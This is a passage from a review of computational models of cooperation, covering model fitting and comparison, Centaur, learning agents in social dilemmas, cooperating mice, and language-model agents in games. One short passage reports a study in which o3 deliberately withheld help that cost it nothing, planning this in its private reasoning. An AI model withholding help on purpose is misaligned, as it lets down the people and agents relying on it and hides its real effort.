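λ is also hard to estimate for people at the extremes. With partners who are sure to cooperate, an agent with λ = 0.8 cooperates 98% of the time, so about 40% of such agents will cooperate in all 50 rounds of an experiment. For them, the best-fitting λ is the highest value that the program allows, so a cluster of estimates at the limit is a sign of this problem. Including harder choices solves this, such as giving up 4 so that the partner gains 1, where an agent with λ = 0.8 is undecided.

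*How the self-concept structures social role learning* gives an example of successful recovery. Across 200 simulated datasets, the correlations between the true and recovered values of two parameters were 0.948 and 0.996. A high correlation isn't enough to show that the estimates are accurate, because it would also be high if every estimate were twice the true value. It also rises when the simulated people differ more from one another than real people do. The modeller should therefore plot the estimates against the true values over a realistic range.

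### Model comparison

Model comparison asks which candidate gives the observed choices the highest probability, with a penalty for flexibility. A common score is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability that the model gives to all the choices together:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Lower is better. Suppose 50 people face partners with a 25% chance of cooperating and 19 of them cooperate, while another 50 face partners with a 75% chance and 31 cooperate. With the noise set as before, the candidates score as follows:

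| Model | Fitted parameters | Predicted cooperators (25%, 75%) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed caring | 1 | 31, 19 | 158.8 |
| Caring that changes with trust | 2 | 19, 31 | 136.8 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 25, 25 | 138.6 |

The model with changing λ beats the fixed caring model by 22 points, but it beats a coin toss by less than 2. A modeller who compared only the two caring models would report a clear win and might not notice that the winner explains little of what people did. The fixed caring model also predicts the opposite pattern, which its score alone wouldn't show. Modellers should therefore include a trivial model in the comparison and check whether choices simulated from the winner reproduce the pattern of interest.

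The comparison procedure needs testing too. In model recovery, the modeller simulates data from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to each dataset and counts how often the procedure selects the model that generated the data. *The value of confidence*, a study of learning without feedback, did this and also calculated the reverse probability, that a selected model had generated the data. These probabilities can differ considerably. Suppose the procedure selects the changing-λ model for 90% of the datasets it generated, but also for 40% of those generated by the inequity-aversion model. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, a selected changing-λ model has a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, of having generated the data.

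When a comparison fails this test, usually either one flexible model fits best whichever model produced the data, or close rivals win about equally often whichever of them produced it. The result depends on the number of trials, the noise and the parameter values. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* cautiously tested recovery at settings where the rival models were most alike, with predictions that correlated at about 0.94. Recovery at settings where the models obviously differ is little evidence of recovery in the difficult cases. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) provides worked examples and code for running such tests.

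### Prediction in unseen contexts

A model can outperform the others because it fits peculiarities of one situation. To check for this, the modeller fits it to choices in some contexts and then predicts choices in another without adjusting it. Leaving out random trials is a weaker test because the same contexts then appear in both the fitting and the test data.

A modeller who has observed the inequity-averse agent only with trusted partners, where it cooperates 88% of the time, can fit its behaviour perfectly with a fixed caring weight (λ) of 0.6. With partners who cooperate half the time, this model predicts 95% cooperation, but the agent cooperates only 8% of the time. Refitting λ for each context removes the error, but the estimate falls from 0.6 to about 0.05. A parameter that has to change whenever the situation changes reflects the situation as well as the person, so the model needs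 a term for whatever changed.

The model should also generate choices by itself. Many analyses predict each choice from the participant's real previous choices, which can make a poor model look good. If someone cooperates for eight rounds and defects in the last two, the rule "repeat the previous choice" correctly predicts eight of the nine rounds after the first. But if the rule starts with cooperation and then runs on its own choices, it cooperates in every round and misses the final defections, which a theory of cooperation should explain.

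### Removing one component at a time

A complete model may contain parts that don't affect its behaviour. Modellers look for them by removing one component at a time and seeing which behaviour disappears, a procedure engineers call ablation.

The effect of removing a component depends on how it is removed. In the first repair, setting the slope to zero leaves λ = 0.1, and the agent always prefers to defect. Replacing the changing λ with its average of 0.3 leaves an agent that cooperates only when p is below 0.5, the reverse of the intact model's behaviour. Both results show that conditional cooperation needs the slope, but they suggest very different roles for it. When the aim is to explain data, the modeller should also refit the remaining parameters, because another component may be able to compensate for the missing one.

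The effect of removing a part also depends on the other settings. Albarracin and colleagues switched off their agents' ability to learn about each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. Both agents in a pair had the same λ.

| λ of both agents | Mutual cooperation with learning | Mutual cooperation without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
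| 0.7 | 99% | 100% |

Someone who tested only λ = 0.5 would conclude that learning was unnecessary. If removing a part changes nothing, the part may be useless, another part may duplicate it, or the test may not have required it. Only the first possibility is a good reason to delete it. Removing a part shows what the simulated agent needs, which isn't necessarily what people need.

### Centaur: prediction without a stated mechanism

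Instead of combining parts by hand, researchers can train one large model on human choices so that it learns the regularities from the data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Centaur. It is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

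The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not seen, using the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and established cognitive models 0.56. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur scored better than the cognitive models in every experiment but one.

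The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. Each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everyone, although researchers normally fit such models to each person. Centaur could adapt its predictions using a participant's earlier choices.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur in new situations. When a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships in a familiar learning task, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the cognitive model did (0.51 against 0.61, where lower is better). When a third option was added to a two-option task, Centaur scored 0.42 and the cognitive model for that task scored 0.98. But that model was easy to beat, because it used parameters from the two-option version and did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10. In a test closer to cooperation, Centaur predicted what people would do in four economic games with 64% accuracy,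 but what an artificial player would do with only 35%. Human participants had also found people easier to predict.

The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what follows from it. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu traced much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the same choice. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when the researchers removed the task description, but did worse than those models in some tasks when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

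Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran further tests on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices and still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of past choices, it beat them on two. But it did best with the original instructions, so it was using some of their content. Its failure to follow the false order is also ambiguous, because the transcript showed people who were plainly not following it. A clearer test would give the order to real participants and have Centaur predict their choices.

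Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found the more serious problem for simulation in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, when they let Centaur respond to its own choices instead of a person's. In one task, the better of two options switched halfway through. Centaur often adapted weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had become worse. This result is weakened by the fact that the study compared Centaur with a simple learning model instead of new human data. In a second task, which did use human data, people explored more when they had more choices left, and Centaur failed to reproduce the effect. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, and a simulation can match average behaviour without matching how behaviour changes over time.

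Other critics object that even perfect prediction would not provide an explanation. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that a theory of memory rules some things out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, and argue that Centaur's training method could fit invented data with that pattern just as well. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), add that Centaur faced no severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it did not work like a person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that comparing only outputs gives the same score to any two systems that produce the same answers, however they arrive at them. Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning Centaur into a theory as the next step.

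The worked model supports the critics on this point. Its fixed caring agent and its inequity-averse agent both cooperate with trusted partners 88% of the time, so even the most accurate possible predictions of those choices would not show which agent made them. Only trials on which the two mechanisms lead to different choices can show this. A predictor trained without such trials may have learned either mechanism or neither.

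Centaur can still help people who build theories. Binz and colleagues used it to find choices that a simple model should have been able to predict but didn't. In a task where people chose between two products using expert ratings, the simple model had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. In the choices the simple model missed, people sometimes followed one reliable expert against the majority. After the team let the simple model blend the two strategies, its AIC fell to 71.7, and it remained readable. A modeller of cooperation could use a flexible predictor in the same way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable and find what a model with λ or α fails to predict.

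Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, tested whether theories found without any new human data apply to people. In each of 25 cycles, their automated system designed experiments to distinguish between two theories of how people choose between products, ran them on Centaur, and rewrote the losing theory. On ten human experiments, the two final theories had squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook rules the system started from. The better of the new theories was typically off by about 14 percentage points, and the textbook rules by about 33 and 40. When the same system used human participants instead of Centaur, its theories reached a squared error of 0.018, but it had developed them on those same ten experiments.

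This is the best evidence so far that an imperfect simulator can help to find good theories. Jagadish and colleagues explain that the simulator only has to be right about the differences between rival theories. Their task suited Centaur because it resembled the training data, each choice was independent of the last and participants received no feedback. In repeated cooperation, by contrast, participants see what their partner just did, and their next choice depends on it. Binz and colleagues list economic games among the areas they still want to add to the training data. For cooperation, Centaur is therefore more useful for screening one-shot experiments than for replacing participants.

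### From the laboratory to everyday life

A model can pass all these tests and still describe only how people behave in games. In *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez compared participants' choices in several games with their social behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. The games explained both poorly, and none correlated significantly with the field behaviour. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies, in which 39.7% of the reported correlations between laboratory and field were statistically significant and the average correlation was 0.14.

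A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. A modeller who used it to guess which of two people would behave more generously outside the laboratory would be right about 54% of the time. The share of significant results is well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the link is probably real, although selective publication may have inflated it.

Part of the weakness could come from measurement. Whether someone helps on a given afternoon depends on their mood, how rushed they are and many other things. Suppose 60% of the variation in a game score and 30% of the variation in a single field behaviour reflect stable differences between people. A true correlation of 0.33 would then appear as 0.33 × √(0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14. A modeller who wants to predict individuals should average several field behaviours for each person to reduce this problem.

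Context may explain more of it. If moving from the laboratory to the street raised everyone's λ by the same amount, the most caring people in the laboratory would still be the most caring outside. The ranking changes only if people respond differently to the move. For example, a person with λ = 0.1 + 0.4p would care less about strangers (p = 0.25) than someone with a constant λ of 0.3, but more about friends (p = 1). An experiment that measured both people only with strangers would wrongly predict which of them cares more about friends.

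The evidence on individuals does not settle whether games can predict the average effect of a change, such as showing people how many others cooperate. A game might correctly predict the direction of that effect but give almost no indication of who will respond. To test predictions of the average effect, a modeller would fit the model to laboratory choices, predict the effect in a field setting before making the change, and compare the prediction with the result. Nobody should use a λ estimated in a game to select employees, borrowers or anyone else whose later conduct matters.

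## Building the mechanisms into simulated agents

In the worked model, an agent chooses once between two options. In a sequential social dilemma, agents act in a simulated world for hundreds of steps, and cooperating may mean cleaning something up or leaving food uneaten. Researchers can use these dilemmas to test whether a mechanism such as inequity aversion still produces cooperation when agents must also learn how to cooperate.

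### Why independent learners fail

In the game Clean Up, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Waste collects in a river, and once it fills the river, apples stop growing. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no points.

Suppose an agent spends 20 steps cleaning, which makes 10 more apples grow, and five agents, including the cleaner, share them equally, so each gets 2. If the cleaner could have eaten 4 apples in the same time, cleaning leaves it 2 apples worse off, although the group gains at least 6.

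Learning adds a second difficulty. Most agents in these games use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and repeat the ones that bring more reward than expected. An independent learner learns only from its own rewards. The extra apples that cleaning produces grow later and other agents eat most of them, so the cleaner's rewards hardly reflect its work. When Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five independent learners with a standard algorithm, each group harvested about 250 apples in 1,000 steps. Some groups with a built-in concern for others harvested about 1,500.

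Mohamed and colleagues used two more games. In Escape Room, each of five agents repeatedly chooses between a lever, a door and staying put. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls the lever. If at least three agents pull it at the same step, every agent at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door, but independent learners never learn to pull because pulling benefits only other agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that regrow only near other apples, so whoever eats the last ones in a patch destroys it for everybody. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

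### Inequity aversion in a learning agent

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents the inequity aversion of Fehr and Schmidt. Rewards in a sequential game arrive at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which old rewards gradually fade:

total now = d × previous total + current reward

Each agent learns from its own reward minus a penalty for earning less than other agents (α) or more than them (β). The penalty for earning more leads agents to share the cleaning.

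Values of β estimated from people can't be copied into this design unchanged. Suppose d is 0.9 and an agent is ahead of its only partner. Eating an apple raises its lead by 1 at first, then by 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. With a β of 0.33, the average estimate for people, an apple worth 1 point eventually leads to 3.3 points in penalties, so the agent does better not to eat. The agent gains from eating only if β is below 0.1.

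These agents also read one another's rewards, which people cannot do.

### Judging others by one's own experience

Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate the others' rewards instead, in four steps:

1. The agent learns to predict its own reward from its action and from what it observes before and after. An agent that only cleans would soon forget what an apple is worth, so it keeps relearning from up to 2,048 stored steps on which it gained or lost points.
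2. It applies this prediction to what the other agents observe and do. This is possible because each observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so an apple straight ahead looks the same from anyone's position.
3. It keeps a running total of the estimates for each agent. It can also add a look-ahead, which is its own estimate of how much it could still earn in the other's position. Without the look-ahead, a cleaner seems badly off even when apples are about to grow for it.
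4. It feeds the totals into a social preference. This can be inequity aversion or simple benevolence, which makes the agent better off when the others' average total rises.

The first three steps give an agent an understanding of the other agents, and the fourth gives it concern for them. The design still gives agents more information than people have, because during training each agent receives everything the others observe.

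The social preference can change the agent's reward, so that being ahead counts as a loss. Alternatively, it can change how the agent learns from its actions, so that it repeats those after which the others did better than expected, as well as those that benefited itself. Inequity aversion worked much better as a change to the reward, because the second method does not push an agent to give up its lead. Benevolence generally worked better with the second method.

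### Results in the three games

The table shows each group's average total over eight training runs, with the poorest agent's score in brackets. Agents with "true rewards" read the others' rewards directly. Agents with "own estimates" used the better place for each preference, and the inequity-averse ones also used the look-ahead.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
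| Independent | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Benevolent, own estimates | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, own estimates | 17 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

In Escape Room, agents could reach the best possible total using estimates, but most designs failed. Of the 16 designs that used estimates, seven came close to the best total with two agents, and only two or three did with five or more.

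In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents did better with their own estimates of rewards than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that true rewards exaggerated how far behind the cleaners were. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw true rewards stopped eating, so the team had to give them a weak one. This doesn't mean that estimating rewards is better than knowing them, because only the agents that used estimates had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their harvest.

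In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents harvested 657 apples when they had true rewards and 416 when they had to estimate them. Estimating was hardest in this game because the agents had to recognise rewards in images and the beam's large penalty dominated what they learned. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, although their results varied enormously between runs.

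The inequity-averse agents with estimates harvested 271 apples, which is weak evidence of restraint because a control group harvested 302. The control agents ignored one another and differed from the independent learners only in the scale of their own rewards. The benevolent agents' harvest of 416 is stronger evidence. They ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 108 in the control group and step 46 among the independent learners, so they left apples to regrow.

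The team tuned the weights separately for each game, and the best values differed greatly. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead worked best with a β of 1 in Escape Room with five agents, but 0.03 in Clean Up with three. A designer therefore can't expect one β to work everywhere.

### Who did the work

A group can produce a lot while dividing the work unfairly. Among the benevolent agents with true rewards in Clean Up, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Among the inequity-averse agents with estimates, the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, not far above the 40% they would do under an equal split, and the group produced only about 12% fewer apples than the benevolent group.

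Estimating rewards did not by itself make agents fairer. When benevolent agents used estimates in their reward, the poorest again ended with nothing. Their objective allows this because benevolence values the others' average, which can be the same whether rewards are spread evenly or one agent has everything. In Commons Harvest, one benevolent agent using true rewards rather than estimates took about 560 of its group's 657 apples.

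In the game Escape Room, some agents have to pull a lever, and in every successful group the same three agents lost a point each episode while the other two earned 10 each. Mohamed and colleagues added a record of what each agent had earned in earlier episodes, which reduced the value of further gains to agents that had been ahead. In one inequity-averse group, the poorest agent then gained an average of 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

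The total fell because the agents didn't coordinate. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If five agents decide independently, the chance that exactly three pull is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, and this is how often it happened. Giving all agents the same accurate ledger hardly helped, because they had enough information about who had pulled it before but no way to agree on whose turn it was.

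### Seeing less and wanting different things

The look-ahead that helped inequity-averse agents in Clean Up harmed them when each agent saw only the area around itself. Agents without memory harvested nothing with the look-ahead, compared with 111 apples when it was removed. Their estimates of one another's rewards were still almost perfect, and the look-ahead also ruined cooperation among agents with true rewards. It failed because it assessed the other agent's prospects from a part of the map that the agent had not learned to value from its own position. Benevolent agents with estimated rewards, whose preference included no look-ahead, still harvested about 1,280 apples.

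Judging others by one's own experience should also cause problems when others want different things. The team tested this in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents. In inequity-averse groups, the poorest member still scored 224 points when agents estimated each other's rewards, compared with 117 when they saw the true rewards. But the test was too easy to show whether self-reference misleads agents. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others in every type of group, even when everyone could see the true rewards, so the agents using estimates didn't lack any information that the others had used.

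A harder test would give agents entirely different sources of reward. An agent that earns points only from apples would treat a partner that lives on pears as starving, and might keep sacrificing apples to help it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle such cases. They suggest that the agent use its own experience as a first guess about others and correct it by watching what they choose.

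### Prediction without caring

Albarracin and colleagues separate understanding from caring more strictly. Their agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions that should bring about outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. Each agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma and infers from its partner's moves how cooperative the partner is, how much it reciprocates, how consistently it chooses and how large its caring weight, λ, is. The agent's own λ stays fixed.

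Agents with this ability and a λ of 0 never cooperated with each other, while those with a λ of 0.6 almost always did. When the two types were paired for 100 rounds, the caring agent (λ of 0.6) kept cooperating while its selfish partner (λ of 0) defected. The caring agent earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner, close to the maximum gap of 5. Human partners might exploit such an agent too.

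Better prediction can't protect the caring agent, because how much it cares (λ) doesn't depend on what it learns about its partner. In this game, the λ needed for cooperation is lowest when the partner is certain to defect, so recognising a selfish partner makes the agent even more willing to cooperate. Learning about a caring partner, with a λ of 0.7, raised mutual cooperation only slightly, from 46.9% to 52.8% when the agent's own λ was 0.4, and from 1.8% to 2.2% when it was 0.2.

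These agents considered only the current round, which limits the conclusion that prediction without caring doesn't produce cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues also tested agents with a λ of 0.3 against tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Agents that planned one round ahead cooperated 47% of the time, while those that planned two rounds ahead cooperated 95% of the time and earned more.

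A selfish agent also has reason to cooperate with a partner that plays tit-for-tat. If the partner is about to cooperate, defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while cooperating once and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8. An agent that makes a new two-round plan every round will therefore keep cooperating and postponing the defection. It doesn't need to care about its partner to cooperate, provided that the partner reciprocates and the agent knows this and plans ahead.

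When both agents had a λ of 0.3, mutual cooperation fell from 20% to 14% if one of them planned three rounds ahead instead of one, because neither agent's next move depended much on the other's last move.

### Caring about those who care

Caring can depend on what the agent has learned about its partner. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe an agent of this type, the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility with one partner is

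U = own payoff + B × partner's payoff

B is the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, that its partner follows this same rule. The agent also considers that the partner may be selfish, or may be an altruist who values both players' payoffs equally regardless of how the other player behaves.

Suppose giving costs 1 and brings the partner 3. Giving is then worth 3B − 1, so the agent gives if B is above one third. The agent starts with a B of 0.5, splits the remaining probability equally between the other two types, and assumes that players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. If the partner moves first and gives, B rises to 0.66 and the agent gives too. If the partner keeps the money, B falls to 0.09 and the agent keeps its own.

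A partner's refusal means something different if the agent has just refused, because a fellow reciprocator would then have good reason to think the agent selfish and would also refuse. B rises to 0.66 in this case, because only the altruist has become less likely. To make this inference, the agent has to consider what its partner believes about it, which could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having the agent work out what an onlooker would conclude from the events that both players saw.

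The agent also becomes more forgiving as it gets to know a partner. If B has reached 0.99, with the rest again divided equally, one unexpected refusal lowers B only to 0.91, and the agent continues to give.

In the worked model, letting λ rise with trust was one way to produce conditional cooperation. The Bayesian Reciprocator's λ also rises with trust, but the slope doesn't have to be chosen separately. Dividing both weights by their sum gives λ = B/(1 + B), which is 0 when the partner certainly isn't a reciprocator and 0.5 when it certainly is. In the same prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates exactly when it is a reciprocator, the agent cooperates once B exceeds about 0.38.

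The team tested the agent in simulated evolution, where successful types spread because others copy them. Costs, benefits and available actions changed with every interaction. Selfish agents won when each pair met only once or twice, but reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. With nine meetings, reciprocators outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of actions went wrong. They could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough interactions were public.

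In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies under most conditions. The cooperative fixed strategies broke down when more than 10% of actions went wrong, while the reciprocators withstood two to three times that rate.

They coped less well with mistakes in what players saw. When pairs met only once and everybody watched, selfish agents took over once observers misread 7.5% of actions. Each observer assumes that everyone saw the same thing, so a justified refusal can look selfish to someone who misread the event that led to it.

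These simulations also made the inference easier than it would be in real life, because the agents knew in advance which types existed. A real partner might be generous only to friends, or only on good days. The evidence comes from simulated populations, so it shows that the mechanism can sustain cooperation but not that people use it.

The rule also lets the agent exploit unconditional altruists, which a designer may not want. B measures only whether the partner is a fellow reciprocator, so the agent gives no weight to the payoff of someone it knows to be an unconditional altruist. It would keep the money and let the altruist go on giving. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call such an agent a "parochial cooperator". A designer who wants to protect generous partners would have to let the weight rise for altruists too, then check whether selfish agents can exploit the change.

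### Cooperating mice and artificial agents

In the work described so far, the designers built the social mechanism into the agent. Researchers can also train an agent on a task that animals perform and check whether it develops a similar mechanism by itself. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, did this with a task that mice perform.

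A transparent divider with holes separated two thirsty mice. Both received water if they poked their noses into their own ports at nearly the same time. The allowed gap shrank from 3 to 0.75 seconds over 30 daily sessions. Of 38 pairs, 76% became better at this than chance would predict. The mice increasingly went to the partner's side, waited for the partner before poking, and touched noses through the divider. An opaque divider made coordination worse and almost eliminated the waiting.

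The researchers recorded nearly 13,000 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes. The share of neurons that tracked the partner's position fell by 76% with the opaque divider in place, while the share that tracked the mouse's own position fell by 23%. Silencing the region for one second before a poke made coordination less successful, but silencing it afterwards had no effect on the next attempt.

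The artificial version had two agents, each with its own small neural network, in a simple grid world. They earned a reward if they reached their ports within two time steps of each other. They also learned to wait by pausing or stepping back when their partner was far away. Their networks carried more information about the partner than those of agents that earned rewards separately.

Jiang and colleagues then removed selected units from the networks. Without the units most active when both agents were near their ports, the agents poked 73% less often. Without those most active when only the agent was near its port, they poked too early and missed more often. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

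### What the resemblance shows

The experiment provides good evidence about what the task requires. An agent that has to act at the same time as its partner needs to know where the partner is, and whichever arrives first has to wait. Mice and artificial networks both learned to do this, although they differ in almost every other way. Agents that could not observe their partners did not learn to coordinate, which directly confirms that a designer should give agents for such tasks reliable information about their partners.

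But as the worked model showed, agents can behave alike for different reasons, especially if the task has only one good solution. The signals inside the two systems are also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they may seem. The researchers looked in both systems for a representation of the partner's position, but a network that receives this position and needs it to earn rewards will almost certainly represent it somewhere.

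The artificial agents and the mice also differed. The agents waited, but the researchers did not expect them to approach or touch each other, because the agents could already see everything they needed. The agents trained for 16 million time steps on the cooperative task, while the mice had 30 half-hour sessions. To test cause, the researchers removed units with a known role from the artificial networks, but in the mice they silenced neurons in the region regardless of what those neurons represented. They acknowledge that the role of specific signals in the mouse brain remains untested.

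UCLA Health's press release *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* describes the result as "shared neural mechanisms". Jiang and colleagues write more cautiously of similar computational principles, but they also suggest that these may be necessary for any intelligent system that cooperates in real time, which two examples cannot establish. The comparison is grade D evidence for a shared mechanism.

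A stronger test would use the artificial agents to predict something new about the mice. For example, researchers could show each agent its partner's position with a delay and record its mistakes, then delay what the mice see of each other. If the mice made the same mistakes, and silencing only their partner-tracking neurons had the same effect as removing the corresponding units from the agents, a shared mechanism would be much more plausible.

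Neither mouse could gain by defecting in this task, either. The artificial agents were independent learners trained with the same algorithm that failed in Clean Up, and they succeeded here because each gained directly from coordinating. The comparison is therefore evidence about coordination, but not about caring or the restraint of self-interest.

Even where defection is rewarded, cooperative behaviour can arise without anything like a social mind. In *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), tiny computer programs evolved from random code. They needed energy to run and copy themselves, and could steal it from a partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost. Stealing became rare, although the programs could not remember earlier encounters and met partners at random. Programs that stole too much drained the energy they needed to copy themselves, though an observer who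 saw only that stealing was rare might credit the programs with restraint. "Cooperation" here means only not stealing, since the programs still reproduced by overwriting their partners.

Ideas from the brain can be useful in design even if the mechanism is not the same. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation, describes agents based on two findings from the mouse experiments: mice process information about themselves and their partner separately, and they represent the partner's position relative to their own. The agents' network had two attention components, and during training one came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings. These agents coped better with new social situations than agents with a single attention component or a standard image-processing network. This supports the design, but the second component might have helped for reasons unrelated to the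 brain, such as added network capacity. A comparison with a single-component network of the same size would help rule out capacity as the explanation.

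## Cooperation in agents built on language models

A language model learns to predict text from human writing, and its developer then trains it further to be a useful assistant. The writing includes stories of people who keep promises and share food, as well as textbooks that explain why a rational player should defect. An agent built on such a model may therefore cooperate, or refuse to, before its designer adds anything based on biology. If the designer adds a caring weight without first measuring how the agent already behaves, they can't tell whether the weight caused the cooperation that follows, and the agent may give too much away.

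### The starting point

The designer should find out how often the agent cooperates, how it responds to partners that cooperate or defect, and what it does in a known last round, when nobody can retaliate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured all of this in 25 models, mostly in games of ten rounds. The table shows three of the models.

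| Model | Cooperation overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |

In the human studies that Affonso cites, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of repeated ones.

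The last round is informative because cooperating can no longer bring later rewards. With the worked model's payoffs, an agent that understands this and trusts its partner still needs a λ of at least 0.4 to cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro behaved like a selfish agent that reciprocates only while doing so benefits it. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like a caring agent, although Affonso acknowledges that it may not have reasoned about the end of the game.

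The overall cooperation rates are harder to compare because the models did not all face the same partners. Nine of the most capable models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played one another. At the response rates in the table, Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 71% of the time with partners that cooperate in 75% of rounds, but only 31% of the time with partners that cooperate in 30%. GPT-5 Nano would cooperate at most 2% of the time with either.

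Results for one version of a model do not reliably predict results for the next. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's models it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. The designer therefore has to repeat the measurements whenever the underlying model changes.

Several recent language models cooperate conditionally, whereas the worked model needed an extra term to do so. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated on average 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more when a partner's reputation was good (62%) than when it was bad (42%).

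A low rate of helping can also come from incompetence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which agents could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 often withheld help deliberately, and 39.3% of its private reasoning contained plans to do so, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-4.1 mini the figure was only 0.3%, but it still did badly because it made mistakes. More concern for others might change o3's behaviour, but it would do little to improve GPT-4.1 mini's performance.

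### Instructions and stories

An agent's instructions can hide its disposition. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own points in four one-shot social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was among the most cooperative models in Affonso's repeated games, cooperating about 70% of the time. The comparison is loose because the games differed in more than the instruction, but a model's defection in *CoopEval* may reflect the instruction to maximise points rather than its disposition.

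Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules of the games. Under the original rules, the six models they tested achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Letting players agree on payments that depended on their actions raised this to 80%, and letting them hand their choice to a mediator raised it to 70%. Repeating the game with the same partner gave 59%, while showing each player's record to new partners gave 23% to 32%. Where the designer controls the rules, changing them may therefore be easier than changing the agent.

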